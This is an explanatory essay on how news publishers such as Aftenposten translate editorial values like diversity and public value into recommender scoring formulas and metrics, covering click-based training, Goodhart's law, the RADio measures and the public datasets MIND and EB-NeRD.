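# How news organisations turned editorial values into recommender targets, and what AI developers can learn from it

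## How a news recommender ranks stories and what it is trained to maximise

A news recommender is software that chooses and orders news stories for readers. Newspapers, broadcasters and news apps use recommenders on home pages, in newsletters and in the "read more" boxes under articles. Some recommenders order stories differently for each reader, which is called personalisation, while others show everyone the same list. Both kinds sort stories by a number, and someone at the news organisation has to decide what that number measures. Editors had long chosen and ordered stories by judgement, guided by editorial values such as importance, impartiality and diversity. Few newsrooms had ever needed to express these values as numbers.

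AI developers face a similar task. They write down how a model should behave, then train it with a reward signal, a score that marks some of its answers as better than others. Like publishers, they need measurable stand-ins for qualities that are hard to measure, and they have to find them while competing for paying users.

### An editor's front page and a ranked feed

The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page at a time, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors traditionally filled those places by hand, several times a day. An editor can weigh each story against the rest of the page and lead with a dull but important parliamentary vote because readers ought to know about it. Newspapers also have sections, so a football report and a budget analysis rarely compete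 for the same spot. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), Higley, Burke and colleagues describe building POPROX, a research platform that emails personalised selections of Associated Press stories. They found that recommender research had concentrated on ordering a single list, where every story competes with every other on one scale.

Many publishers use both editors and software to place stories. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper. Editors place the first four stories on the front page and three or four more further down, and software fills as many as 90% of the remaining positions. Not every newsroom wants personalisation. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen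 and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. Seven organisations personalised some part of their service. One had removed personalisation after trying it for six months, partly because it conflicted with the idea that all readers should get the same newspaper.

### The ranking pipeline

A recommender usually works in stages. Candidate generation narrows the stock of stories to a pool, and a story outside that pool cannot appear, however well it would have scored. On a large platform, an algorithm selects the pool. At Aftenposten, editors control it with rules that guarantee a minimum number of certain kinds of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long stories from some sections stay eligible.

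Scoring then gives each candidate a number. Aftenposten's software computes several and combines them. A popularity score counts recent clicks. A performance score reflects how often readers clicked the story when they saw it on the front page. A recency score combines the time of publication with a "news value" that journalists enter when they publish. Each score runs from 0 to 100. Popularity originally had a weight of 0.50 and the other two had 0.25 each. In late 2023 the newspaper tested a version with a fourth score, for the story's predicted relevance to the individual reader:

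total = 0.40 × popularity + 0.20 × recency + 0.20 × performance + 0.20 × personal relevance

Three of these four parts are based on clicks, and together they make up 80% of the weight. The journalists' estimate of a story's importance affects the ranking only through the recency score, whose weight fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when personalisation was added.

Scoring rates each story separately. Re-ranking then reorders the scored list to serve a second aim as well, often diversity, which is a property of the whole list. If the five highest-scoring stories all report the same match, a re-ranker can keep the best one near the top and move stories on other subjects above the other four.

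Business rules are hand-written instructions that block, boost or lower certain items whatever the model's score. Twelve of the 15 people Kareem and colleagues interviewed mentioned them. Under one such rule, weather stories expire at a set time. One organisation removes political titles from its "if you liked this" suggestions because it does not want to promote a political persuasion. The product team member who described this rule said that different teams had written similar rules in different ways. Another interviewee recalled a recommender that attached an article about Holocaust Memorial Day to a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue. Editors objected to the pairing, which the recommender had made because the texts were similar.

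### How a model learns from clicks

The personal part of a score usually comes from a model trained on recorded clicks. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) follows a widely used procedure. The model turns a reader's history and each candidate's headline into lists of numbers of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total predicts a click. To train the model, engineers compare each clicked story in the record with a few randomly chosen stories from the same display that the reader didn't click. They adjust the model's settings until the clicked stories tend to score higher than the others.

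The training procedure does not take a story's importance or accuracy into account. It counts an unclicked story as a negative example even if the reader already knew the news or never noticed the headline. The model that Higley and colleagues adopted for POPROX also uses only headlines, so it learns which headlines attract which readers without using the topic labels and other information that the Associated Press supplies with each story.

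Aftenposten uses a different technique, collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in who clicked what to predict that readers with similar histories will want similar stories. The newspaper retrains its model every three hours on subscribers' behaviour over the previous 21 days, leaving out articles with fewer than 100 clicks.

### Ranking accuracy, click-through rate and A/B tests

Engineers normally test a model on old data first. They hide some recorded clicks, have the model rank the stories, and check how near the top the clicked ones land. The usual measure is NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. In its common form, a clicked story scores 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and steadily less below that. Engineers then divide the total by the highest total possible, so a perfect order scores 1. Higley and colleagues note that most research on news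 recommendation stops at this kind of offline test. A high NDCG means that the model reproduces past clicks well. If the old system never showed readers a story they would have valued, that story has no recorded clicks, and ranking it highly adds nothing to the score.

Click-through rate (CTR) is the share of displayed items that readers click. Publishers measure it on a live system and compare it between versions with an A/B test, which assigns each user at random to one version. Aftenposten ran such a test for 34 days on about 58,000 subscribers and used the personal relevance score for half of them.

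CTR rose from 0.524 to 0.601, a gain of 14.6%, mostly because readers in the personalised group scrolled less, so 11.7% fewer stories appeared on their screens. They clicked only 1.2% more stories. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that readers found what interested them with less effort. That is plausible, since readers abandoned clicked articles no more often than before. But scrolling less also meant that they saw fewer headlines they had not been looking for, which an editor might consider a drawback.

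### Why clicks became the usual target

A system's optimization target is the number it is trained or tuned to maximise. News recommenders have mostly used some measure of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, time spent, shares and return visits. Clicks are the most convenient measure because there are so many of them. In Aftenposten's test of 1,621 articles, journalists could have supplied one judgement of news value per article, while readers supplied some 675,000 clicks. Clicks also arrive within minutes, whereas a cancelled subscription may come months after the stories that caused it. A product manager interviewed by Kareem and colleagues said the team's biggest difficulty was that the organisation wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform but could optimize and measure only clicks and plays.

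Advertising gave publishers a commercial reason to maximise clicks. A publisher that sells advertising space earns more when readers open more pages, and Holzleitner and colleagues note that even a 1% rise in clicks means higher revenue for such a business. But more clicks don't always bring in more advertising revenue. Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021), in *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, studied Gunosy, a Japanese news app, where experts and a list of vulgar or violent words were used to separate high-quality from low-quality articles. Readers clicked the low-quality articles more but read less of each one. In a month-long A/B test, the app then put high-quality articles in the top three positions for half of the users. Advertising sales per user rose by 3.6% on iPhones and 5.6% on Android phones, but clicks on articles fell by 3% to 4%, so a team that judged the change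 by article click-through rate would have rejected it.

Subscriptions change the incentive further because publishers need subscribers to keep paying. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 76% of publishers named subscription and membership as a revenue focus, and 68% named display advertising. It is doubtful that clicks predict whether subscribers stay. The Local News Initiative's *Are news outlets using the wrong metrics to assess sites' success?* (2023) describes data from 106 American outlets in which regular visits were the best predictor of keeping subscribers. Among readers who visited equally regularly, more page views and more time spent were sometimes associated with more cancellations. These are only correlations, but they are evidence against the assumption behind Aftenposten's test that higher engagement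 is a sign of loyalty, which the test was too short to check.

Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, come closer to establishing cause and effect. They followed a major European newspaper's registered users for 40 weeks and used shifts in supply and a national election to separate the influence of articles from readers' tastes. Articles with emotionally charged us-versus-them language raised time on the site but brought no additional subscriptions. Around the election, one extra click on such an article lowered the weekly chance of subscribing by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. This estimate describes only people whose reading the election changed; it cannot hold for readers in general, whose average weekly chance of subscribing was only 0.63%. Averaged over domestic readers in the election weeks, the drop was about 0.24 percentage points. Even their most cautious calculation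 puts the loss at $1.76 per click, against one to three cents of extra advertising income. In simple correlations from the same data, clicks on polarising articles and subscriptions rose together, so an editor relying on a dashboard would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The BBC, where editors review a recommender's output before release, gets most of its money from a licence fee that British households pay whether they click or not. This gives it a reason to serve people whom a commercial publisher could ignore, but also a reason to count usage, because households that rarely use the BBC may stop paying or resent the charge. That pressure is growing. The UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), by a committee of MPs, points to falling numbers of payers, and the government has not decided how to fund the corporation from 2028. *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*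 (Hibbs, 2026) reports that the prime minister told MPs on 30 November that there was no decision on reforming the fee.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A click is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the publisher wants, such as a story's worth to the reader. Proxies are unavoidable, and even a loose one can be useful for description. The most-clicked stories over a year, for example, probably include many that mattered. But a proxy becomes less reliable when a system selects for it. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) observe that entertaining items may satisfy a short-term need while informative ones bring benefits later. A click records only the moment of choice, so a recommender that picks the stories with the highest predicted click rates will disproportionately pick those whose appeal exceeds their worth. Reporters who see which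 headlines rise will then write more like them, which further weakens the connection between clicks and worth.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. One defence is to watch a second measure that the system does not optimise. Aftenposten counted clicks as "cancelled" if the reader left within five seconds or scrolled through less than a tenth of the article. The rate of cancelled clicks was 1.5% in both groups, fair evidence that personalisation had not simply promoted misleading headlines.

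### Blending clicks with public value

Another defence is to put the editorial value into the target itself. Suppose that a newsroom gives every story a public value score, a number for how well the story serves the public, and blends it with the predicted click score:

blended score = λ × clicks + (1 − λ) × value

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the ranking depends only on clicks, and at 0 it depends only on public value. Here are three invented stories, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

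| Story | Clicks | Value | Blend, λ = 0.8 | Blend, λ = 0.6 | Blend, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity divorce | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Hospital waiting times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Council budget | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With λ at 0.4, the council budget story ranks first and the divorce story last. With λ at 0.6, the hospital story ranks first. With λ at 0.8, the order is divorce, hospital, budget, the same as ranking by clicks alone. The newsroom could then truthfully say that public value makes up 20% of its formula, but readers would see no difference. The order of these stories doesn't change until public value has a weight above 37.5%.

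Differences in scale can also cancel a weight. If the click score runs from 0 to 100 and the value score from 0 to 1, then even λ = 0.1, which nominally gives value 90% of the weight, ranks the divorce first with 9.09, ahead of the hospital story with 6.54 and the budget with 3.81. Aftenposten avoids this by putting every component on the same range. One engineer told Kareem and colleagues that their team converts all scores to between 0 and 1 so that coworkers can tell a high score from a low one.

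Scores can bunch together even when they share a common range. Suppose cautious editors rate the three stories 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for public value. With 80% of the weight on value, the blended scores are 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54, so the divorce story still ranks first. The ranking depends on how far apart the weighted scores are, which readers can't tell from a published list of weights.

### Five steps from a stated value to a running system

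Turning a newsroom's stated value into software that acts on it takes five steps, and the value can weaken or disappear at any of them. Aftenposten's handling of diversity shows what each step involves.

1. Choosing a value. The newspaper's stated purpose is to strengthen democracy and freedom of speech through trustworthy journalism. For the recommender, the team narrowed this to spreading information widely, supporting informed debate and avoiding filter bubbles, in which readers see an ever narrower range of news.
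2. Defining its measure. The team measured diversity by how evenly displayed and clicked stories spread across sections such as world news, culture and sport. A front page could do well on this measure while all its political stories shared one viewpoint.
3. Giving it weight. Diversity had no term in the ranking formula. Editors' rules for the pool gave it some protection, and beyond that any improvement had to come as a by-product.
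4. Deciding on release. A release criterion is the result that a system must reach before it goes live. Aftenposten compared the two versions on two indicators of engagement and five of journalistic value. Displayed stories were spread slightly more evenly in the personalised version: the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality, fell from 0.650 to 0.615. The newspaper put that version into production.
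5. Tracking success afterwards. The team monitors readers' responses and goes over results with the newsroom. Where managers see only click-through rate from week to week, later adjustments to weights and rules will tend to favour clicks, even in a system that began with other aims.

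## Theory: turning democratic and editorial values into measures

Aftenposten counted a front page as diverse if its stories were spread evenly across sections. Computer scientists often take a similar approach, treating diversity as the opposite of similarity, so any mixed list is diverse regardless of what it contains. Scholars of media and law ask what diversity is supposed to achieve. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) calls a selection of news normatively diverse if it informs readers and supports them in their role in a democratic society. To build this into a recommender, someone has to decide what that role is and then find a measure of how well its recommendations support readers in it.

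### Intra-list diversity

The usual computer-science measure is intra-list diversity, the average distance between all possible pairs of items in a list. For a list of n items,

intra-list diversity = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Vrijenhoek traces the standard formula to 2011, ten years after researchers began complaining that recommenders based on similarity produced monotonous lists. The formula works for films and job adverts as well as for news, because engineers can use any distance measure with it. For news, they mostly compare the words of two articles.

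Suppose a list contains five stories about a new airport runway, all of which quote only politicians from the governing party. The stories share much of their vocabulary, and each of the ten pairs has a distance of 0.3. An engineer then replaces four of them with stories about hospitals, schools, taxes and farming. Every pair now has a distance of 0.9, so intra-list diversity has tripled. But if the new stories also quote only the governing party, readers still get no opposing view.

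### Four models of democracy

What a diverse selection should contain depends on what one expects of citizens. In 2019 Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, described what news recommenders would have to do under four models of democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, turned these descriptions into requirements.

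The liberal model puts individual freedom first and assumes that people know best what they need. A liberal recommender follows each reader's tastes in subject, style and difficulty. It should still tell people about prominent issues, especially at election time, but it can mostly recommend celebrity news and cat videos to a reader who prefers them. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict et al., 2024) observes that most current recommenders follow this model inadvertently. Recommenders trained on clicks fit the model less well than this suggests, because clicks are weak evidence of the autonomous choices that the liberal model respects.

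Under the participatory model, citizens play an active part in their community and should not ignore politics. Readers can see different articles but should see the same topics, at a level of difficulty that suits them. Political viewpoints should appear in proportion to their weight in society, and an empathetic tone is welcome if it helps draw people in.

In the deliberative model, citizens should form their opinions by weighing arguments, including ones they dislike, and aim to reach agreement. A deliberative recommender therefore focuses on the topics at the centre of public debate, gives competing opinions equal space and promotes content written in a calm, impartial style.

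Supporters of the critical model argue that a standard of polite, rational debate hides inequality and excludes people who already go unheard. A critical recommender gives prominence to marginalised groups and allows emotional and provocative writing, but not hate speech or conspiracy theories.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models better than the others and leave the choice to each news organisation. The choice matters because the models conflict. As Vrijenhoek notes, a recommender can't give a fully neutral overview of the news while also giving underrepresented voices a special platform.

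### The five measures and the data they need

The 2020 paper proposed five measures that together distinguish the four models.

Calibration compares a reader's recommendations with their reading history, by topic or by difficulty. It requires that history and a topic label or readability score for every article. A score of 0 means the recommendations match the history exactly.

Fragmentation measures how much readers' recommendation lists differ in the events they cover. Software first groups articles about the same event into "story chains", for example by matching the vocabulary of articles published within three days of each other. Two readers whose lists cover the same events in the same order have a fragmentation of 0, even if they receive different articles. If their lists have no events in common, the score is 1. Comparing every pair of readers on a large site takes too much computing,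 so the RADio researchers compared random pairs.

Activation measures how emotional the writing is, on the theory that strong feelings move people to act. Sentiment-analysis software rates each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The measure ignores the sign, so a furious article and a jubilant one both score high. It requires only the text of the articles. However, Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an emotional article stirs its readers, and that anger leads some people to turn away instead of acting.

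Representation concerns which opinions appear in the recommendations. Ideally, software would recognise each opinion and place it in relation to the others, but this is very hard even for people. The researchers instead suggest counting the politicians and parties that articles mention, which software can look up in a public database.

Alternative voices concerns who is speaking, specifically whether people from minority groups appear in recommendations as often as they do in the available coverage. Measuring this requires information about the ethnicity, gender, disability or sexual orientation of people in the news. Software can guess some of this from names, but no method covers all these characteristics or works consistently. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) also points out that privacy may outweigh the case for diversity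 where a measure would need detailed records of what marginalised groups read.

Following the 2024 paper, the table shows whether higher or lower scores are better under each model. Scores are distances, so a low calibration score means a close match with the reader's history.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topics) | low | high | – | – |
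| Calibration (difficulty) | low | low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | high | low | low | – |
| Activation | – | medium | low | high |
| Representation | – | proportional | equal | inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | medium | – | high |

A dash means that no preference is stated for that model, although according to the text of the 2020 paper, the critical model also calls for low fragmentation. The liberal and participatory models call for opposite levels of topic calibration and fragmentation, so a newsroom that has not chosen between them can measure a rise in fragmentation but cannot tell whether the rise is good or bad.

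### RADio: one formula for all five

The original measures used different scales (calibration had no upper limit, and activation could be negative), and only fragmentation took the order of the stories into account. The RADio method, first published in 2022, expresses all five as a distance between two distributions, meaning two sets of shares that each add up to 1. Q describes the recommended list, and P describes what the newsroom compares it with: the reader's history for calibration, another reader's list for fragmentation, and the pool of available articles for the other three measures.

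Readers are more likely to notice stories at the top, so each story in the list has a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The share of a category x, such as a party or a topic, is then

Q(x) = (sum of 1/rank for stories in category x) ÷ (sum of 1/rank for all stories)

and the distance between the two distributions is

distance = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its categories: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). Entropy is 0 if everything falls into one category and 1 if two categories have half each. The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are identical, their average is the same as both, and the distance is 0. If they have no category in common, the distance is 1. Vrijenhoek and colleagues preferred this to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no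 upper limit and changes when P and Q are swapped.

In an invented example of representation, 60% of the political stories in the pool quote the government and 40% quote the opposition. The recommender picks five stories, of which the first three quote the government and the last two quote the opposition.

1. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 2.283.
2. The government's share is (1 + 0.5 + 0.333) ÷ 2.283 = 0.803, which leaves 0.197 for the opposition. This is Q.
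3. P is 0.6 and 0.4, so the average M is 0.701 and 0.299.
4. The entropies are 0.8795 for M, 0.9710 for P and 0.7161 for Q.
5. The divergence is 0.8795 − 0.4855 − 0.3580 = 0.0360, and its square root is 0.19.

By simple counting, the list matches the pool, since three stories out of five is 60%. The distance of 0.19 comes entirely from placing the opposition last.

The pool's own shares are the right comparison for the participatory model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using equal shares for the deliberative model and inverted shares for the critical one. With these targets, a lower score is better for all three models. The next table applies all three targets to the same five stories and shows what happens when the fourth story moves to the top.

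| List | Proportional target (60/40) | Equal target (50/50) | Inverse target (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, rank ignored | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Original order, rank-weighted | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Fourth story moved to the top | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Moving one story brings the list closer to all three targets, and closest to the deliberative one. Intra-list diversity does not change, because the list still contains the same ten pairs. In the runway example, intra-list diversity rose from 0.3 to 0.9 when the subjects changed, but both versions of the list are 0.49 away from this pool because they quote only the government.

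When Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied the measures to recorded clicks from MSN News, four recommenders trained on clicks scored between 0.984 and 0.990 on intra-list diversity, close to the maximum. This did not surprise the researchers, because they had compared articles by exact words, and two news articles seldom share many. Calculated this way, the measure is of little use for telling a good selection from a poor one.

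### How meaning gets lost in the measure

Now that the measures are on one scale, they no longer show whether a list is above or below the pool. In 2020, activation was a difference that could be positive or negative, and alternative voices was a ratio that equalled 1 when minorities and the majority appeared in proportion to the pool. The new measures are distances, which show only how large the difference is. Suppose people from minorities make up 20% of those mentioned in the pool. A list in which they make up 57% has a distance of 0.33, and so does a list that leaves them out altogether. A newsroom that followed the critical model and aimed only for a high score could therefore reach it by removing minorities from its recommendations. Engineers can prevent this by checking the shares directly, or by choosing a target and aiming for a low distance from it, as in the worked example.

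Random selection can also produce high scores. In the MSN test, it had the highest distance on every measure, including those on which the critical model calls for a high score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the conclusion that random selection suits critical aims.

Measures lose more of their meaning when researchers substitute something they can detect for what they want to know. For the MSN test, the team counted people as minority voices if their software could not match them to a Wikipedia page. This rule puts a famous disability campaigner in the majority and an unknown bank manager in a minority. The researchers call the approach "largely oversimplified". *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) departs further from the original by using the name "alternative voices" for a measure of how far the frames of recommended articles, meaning the angles from which they present an issue,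 differ from those in the reader's history. Whether anyone from a minority appears no longer affects the score. Within five years the label had come to cover a different value, and someone who saw only the label in a table of results would not know.

Even a measure that keeps its meaning depends on small decisions. When the RADio researchers calculated topic calibration for the same recommendations, the average distance was around 0.6 with broad categories such as "sports" and around 0.8 with subcategories such as American football and baseball. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Comparing recommendations with the pool doesn't reveal gaps in the pool itself. If a newspaper hardly covers the opposition, a recommender that hardly shows it will score close to a perfect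 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the list with something outside the newspaper instead, such as competitors' coverage or the distribution of parties in government.

These weaknesses would matter more if a measure became an optimization target, because Goodhart's law applies to diversity as it does to clicks. Vrijenhoek imagines a re-ranker that aims to reflect the political voices in society and, as a result, always puts an article about the largest party first. The rank weights make this quite likely, because the top story in a list of five carries 44% of the total weight. If the largest party's target share is about 44%, putting it first and nowhere else would closely match that share. Each list would be proportional according to the formula, even though readers would see the same party at the top every day.

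### Who makes the decisions

The choice between Wikipedia pages, broad categories and rank weights looks technical, and engineers usually make it. Jonathan Stray, lead author of the paper on human values in recommenders discussed earlier, sees this as a reason not to specify editorial behaviour in prose alone. If a newsroom writes only that its recommender should be impartial, technical specialists must translate that principle into software and make consequential decisions about values that it left open.

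Stray proposes that journalists and technologists jointly create metrics, datasets, feedback methods and evaluation protocols, which engineers already use to build and test systems. These are much more precise than principles, but journalists can help make them without knowing how to design an algorithm. For impartial election coverage, a metric might be the prominence given to each party, with agreed limits. A dataset might contain several hundred pairs of front pages, with editors' judgements of which page in each pair is fairer. A feedback method could let editors flag bad recommendations on the live site, and an evaluation protocol would state which tests a new version must pass and who may stop its release. Engineers would then have far fewer value judgements to make on their own.

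RADio offers one way to organise this work. Vrijenhoek reduces the design of a measure to four questions: which aspect of the stories to measure, what to compare it with, whether the distance between the two should be large or small, and whether a story's rank should count. An editor can answer all four without understanding the underlying mathematics, such as entropy.

Values can still be hard to define when staff work together, though. At the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, Vrijenhoek ran workshops in which editorial, technical and business staff designed measures. The participants chose the split between hard and soft news as a measure of newsworthiness, but rejected it once they saw it in use. They now said that a newsworthy story was one on a subject that mattered at that moment. Measuring this would require an up-to-date list of such subjects, which nobody at the paper was going to maintain.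 The episode supports Stray's argument in one respect, because the staff discovered what they meant by "newsworthy" only after somebody had turned it into a number. It also suggests that the work of translating values into measures is never quite finished, since one vague concept tends to be defined in terms of another.

AI developers who train models on written principles have to make a similar translation, but it is harder for them to see how the model applies those principles. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, contrast newsrooms' use of recommenders with their use of language models. A newsroom can write out the formula a recommender uses to rank stories. It can also adjust its instructions to a language model, but how the model gets from instruction to output remains obscure.

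### The agonistic objection

Some critics doubt that better measures of diversity would serve democracy. Their argument comes from agonism, a theory of democracy that regards conflict as permanent and potentially productive. Its best-known advocate, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, holds that properly political questions have no purely rational solution. In her view, liberty and equality, for example, will always conflict, and a society can only temporarily favour one over the other. Any apparent consensus therefore excludes people who would have chosen differently. Marijn Sax applies this theory to recommenders in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022).

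Sax argues that most work on news diversity draws on liberal and deliberative ideas. Researchers in this tradition assume that people who receive a balanced set of views will become more tolerant, debate more rationally and, ideally, reach agreement. Measures designed for this purpose can neutralise conflict by treating it as a matter of proportions. A list of recommendations with equal shares for every party and a low activation score would count as a deliberative success, even if it left out everyone who rejects the terms on which the parties disagree.

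Sax finds the critical model, which favours high activation and alternative voices, close in spirit to agonism but incomplete. Mouffe wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part, rather than as enemies to be driven out. A recommender that showed people as much provocative content as possible could turn adversaries into enemies. Activation scores can't prevent this because they measure only the strength of emotion. An angry attack on a government's vaccination policy may score the same as an article calling ministers criminals who want to harm the population, but Sax would keep the second kind of article out of the public sphere.

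Sax raises one possible remedy, which is to estimate how much provocation each reader can take before starting to see opponents as illegitimate, but admits that no one can do this reliably yet. It also conflicts with the part of the agonistic argument that concerns power. Publishers would need to collect more data on readers' psychology and politics, which would make readers easier to manipulate. Readers already have little chance of finding out who chose a recommender's aims or whom to contact if they disagree.

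Political theorists have replied that Mouffe caricatures deliberative democracy, which on a more generous reading has room for passion and dispute. The designers of the measures also never claimed to capture democracy in full. The 2020 paper warns of the "formalism trap", the mistake of thinking that mathematics can settle the meaning of a contested social concept. Vrijenhoek argues for "consciously imperfect solutions", whose limits everyone involved understands and which later work can improve.

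Vrijenhoek's answer to a related criticism offers a more direct reply. The criticism is that ethical principles for AI are so flexible that companies can define them to suit themselves. Vrijenhoek accepts that this could happen to diversity measures too, but argues that defining a measure forces an organisation to say exactly what it cares about, which gives outsiders something specific to criticise even if they never see the code. This would provide some of the openness to challenge that agonists want, but only if publishers disclose their definitions, which the method does not require. It also does not answer Sax's point about provocation, because none of the five measures distinguishes a fierce opponent from one who denies the other side's right to be heard.

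Sax concludes that recommenders and diversity measures answer only a small part of the question of what news a democracy needs, without concluding that newsrooms should abandon them.

### From named values to tested systems

*Where are the Values?*, a systematic review published in 2024 by Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues, began with 609 papers from a research database and analysed 183 on news recommenders and values, the earliest from 1995. It identified 40 values and sorted them into five groups. Most of the papers proposed or adapted algorithms, and comparatively few discussed what the values meant. Researchers often tested their algorithms for accuracy without measuring the value they had set out to promote. In terms of the five steps, they chose a value but skipped defining its measure.

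Technical convenience also narrows the choice. Bauer and colleagues describe an interview study in which staff at Dutch and Swiss quality newspapers wanted recommenders to respect transparency, diversity, editorial autonomy, a broad range of information, personal relevance, usability and surprise. Researchers at one of the participating organisations then looked for values that were both desirable and technically feasible, and chose fresh content and surprise. Both are reasonable aims, and the team showed that it could make recommendations fresher without losing accuracy. But a recommender could achieve both with sports news alone, so they don't show much about how well it informs citizens.

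Agreement on a standard measure of diversity seems unlikely. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed practitioners at a broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, all public service institutions in the Netherlands. Even in this small and fairly similar group, people disagreed about which aspects of diversity mattered and how to achieve them. The researchers concluded that organisations should explain what they mean by diversity in a particular system rather than wait for a common definition. This is sensible advice for a single newsroom, but it makes newsrooms harder to compare and means no one can supply a ready-made diversity algorithm for all of them.

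Vrijenhoek wrote in 2026 that the RADio project designed its measures to evaluate recommenders and had not yet built them into a ranking algorithm. Other researchers have begun to do so in *D-RDW* (2025), which describes a recommender that steers its lists towards target distributions chosen in advance, and reports both RADio scores and intra-list diversity. Experiments would be needed to show how such rankings affect what people read or think.

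A newsroom can use theory to work out what it would be promising if it called its recommender diverse, and which data it would need to check that promise, but theory doesn't give it a reason to do the work. Vrijenhoek expects business and strategy teams to release the time and money only if they see a sufficient return or if outside pressure leaves them no choice.

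## Tests on recorded clicks: what research datasets let anyone measure

Most researchers have no news site to test a recommender on, so they test offline, using clicks that a publisher has recorded and released. Such tests cost little, and other researchers can repeat them on the same data. What the publisher recorded determines which editorial values the tests can take into account.

### Predicting hidden clicks

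*MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) describes the Microsoft News Dataset, which covers six weeks of visits to the Microsoft News home page. The model uses clicks from the first four weeks as each reader's history and trains on the fifth week. Researchers then test it on the hidden clicks from the sixth.

Besides NDCG, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked story above a randomly chosen unclicked one. If a reader saw five stories and clicked two, there are six pairs of a clicked and an unclicked story. A model that ranks the clicked stories first and fourth gets four of the six pairs right and scores 0.67. Random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Of the eleven models that Wu and colleagues compared, the weakest scored 0.599 and the best, NRMS, scored 0.678.

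A model can get a high AUC by reproducing the layout of the page where the clicks were recorded. For example, a home page might have a football story at the top and a hospital story at the bottom. Nine in ten readers notice the football story and three in ten notice the hospital story. Readers are equally interested in both, so a fifth of those who notice either story click it. The football story therefore gets 18 clicks per 100 visits and the hospital story gets 6. If the clicks are independent, football accounts for about 77% of visits with a click on only one of the two. On those visits, a model that always ranks football first scores about 0.77 and one that always ranks the hospital story first scores about 0.23, a difference due entirely to the layout.

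Results from Ekstra Bladet, the Danish tabloid whose staff tried to define newsworthiness, are consistent with this. In *EB-NeRD*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) ranked the tabloid's stories by how often they had appeared on readers' screens, using no information about the individual reader, and scored 0.545. Ranking by total clicks scored 0.597, close to the 0.610 for NRMS. Editors may have displayed the more appealing stories more often, so we can't separate a story's appeal from its prominence using recorded clicks alone.

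Offline tests can still rule out models that predict no better than chance. They can also show what a ranking contains, such as the amount of sport or the political parties mentioned, because counting stories requires no readers. They cannot show whether people would read or learn from stories they never saw, or whether a different ranking would bring them back the next day. Even the accuracy of click predictions may differ in live use, as it did at the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

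### What MIND and EB-NeRD contain

Microsoft released MIND as a benchmark, a common test for comparing researchers' models. Ekstra Bladet released its own dataset, EB-NeRD, in 2024.

| | MIND | EB-NeRD |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Microsoft News, an aggregator | Ekstra Bladet, a newspaper |
| Period | 12 October to 22 November 2019 | 27 April to 8 June 2023 |
| Readers | 1,000,000 | 1,103,602 |
| Articles | 161,013 in English | 125,541 in Danish |
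| Recorded displays | 15.8 million | 38.0 million |
| Article text | title and summary; links to full text have expired | title, summary and full text |
| Article labels | category, people and organisations named | the same, plus topic, sentiment and article type |
| Reader data | clicks and times | also reading time, scrolling, device and subscription; age, gender and postcode for some |

Neither dataset records the viewpoints in an article or how important editors considered it. The category labels are enough to calculate topic calibration, one of the RADio measures, but researchers who want to know which political parties appear must extract the names themselves. In MIND, all political news has the single label "politics".

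Many of the articles in these datasets have little to do with public affairs. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) report that about 30% of MIND's articles are in the "news" category and 17% of those are about politics, or roughly one article in twenty overall. In EB-NeRD, 28,000 of the 125,000 articles are labelled as news.

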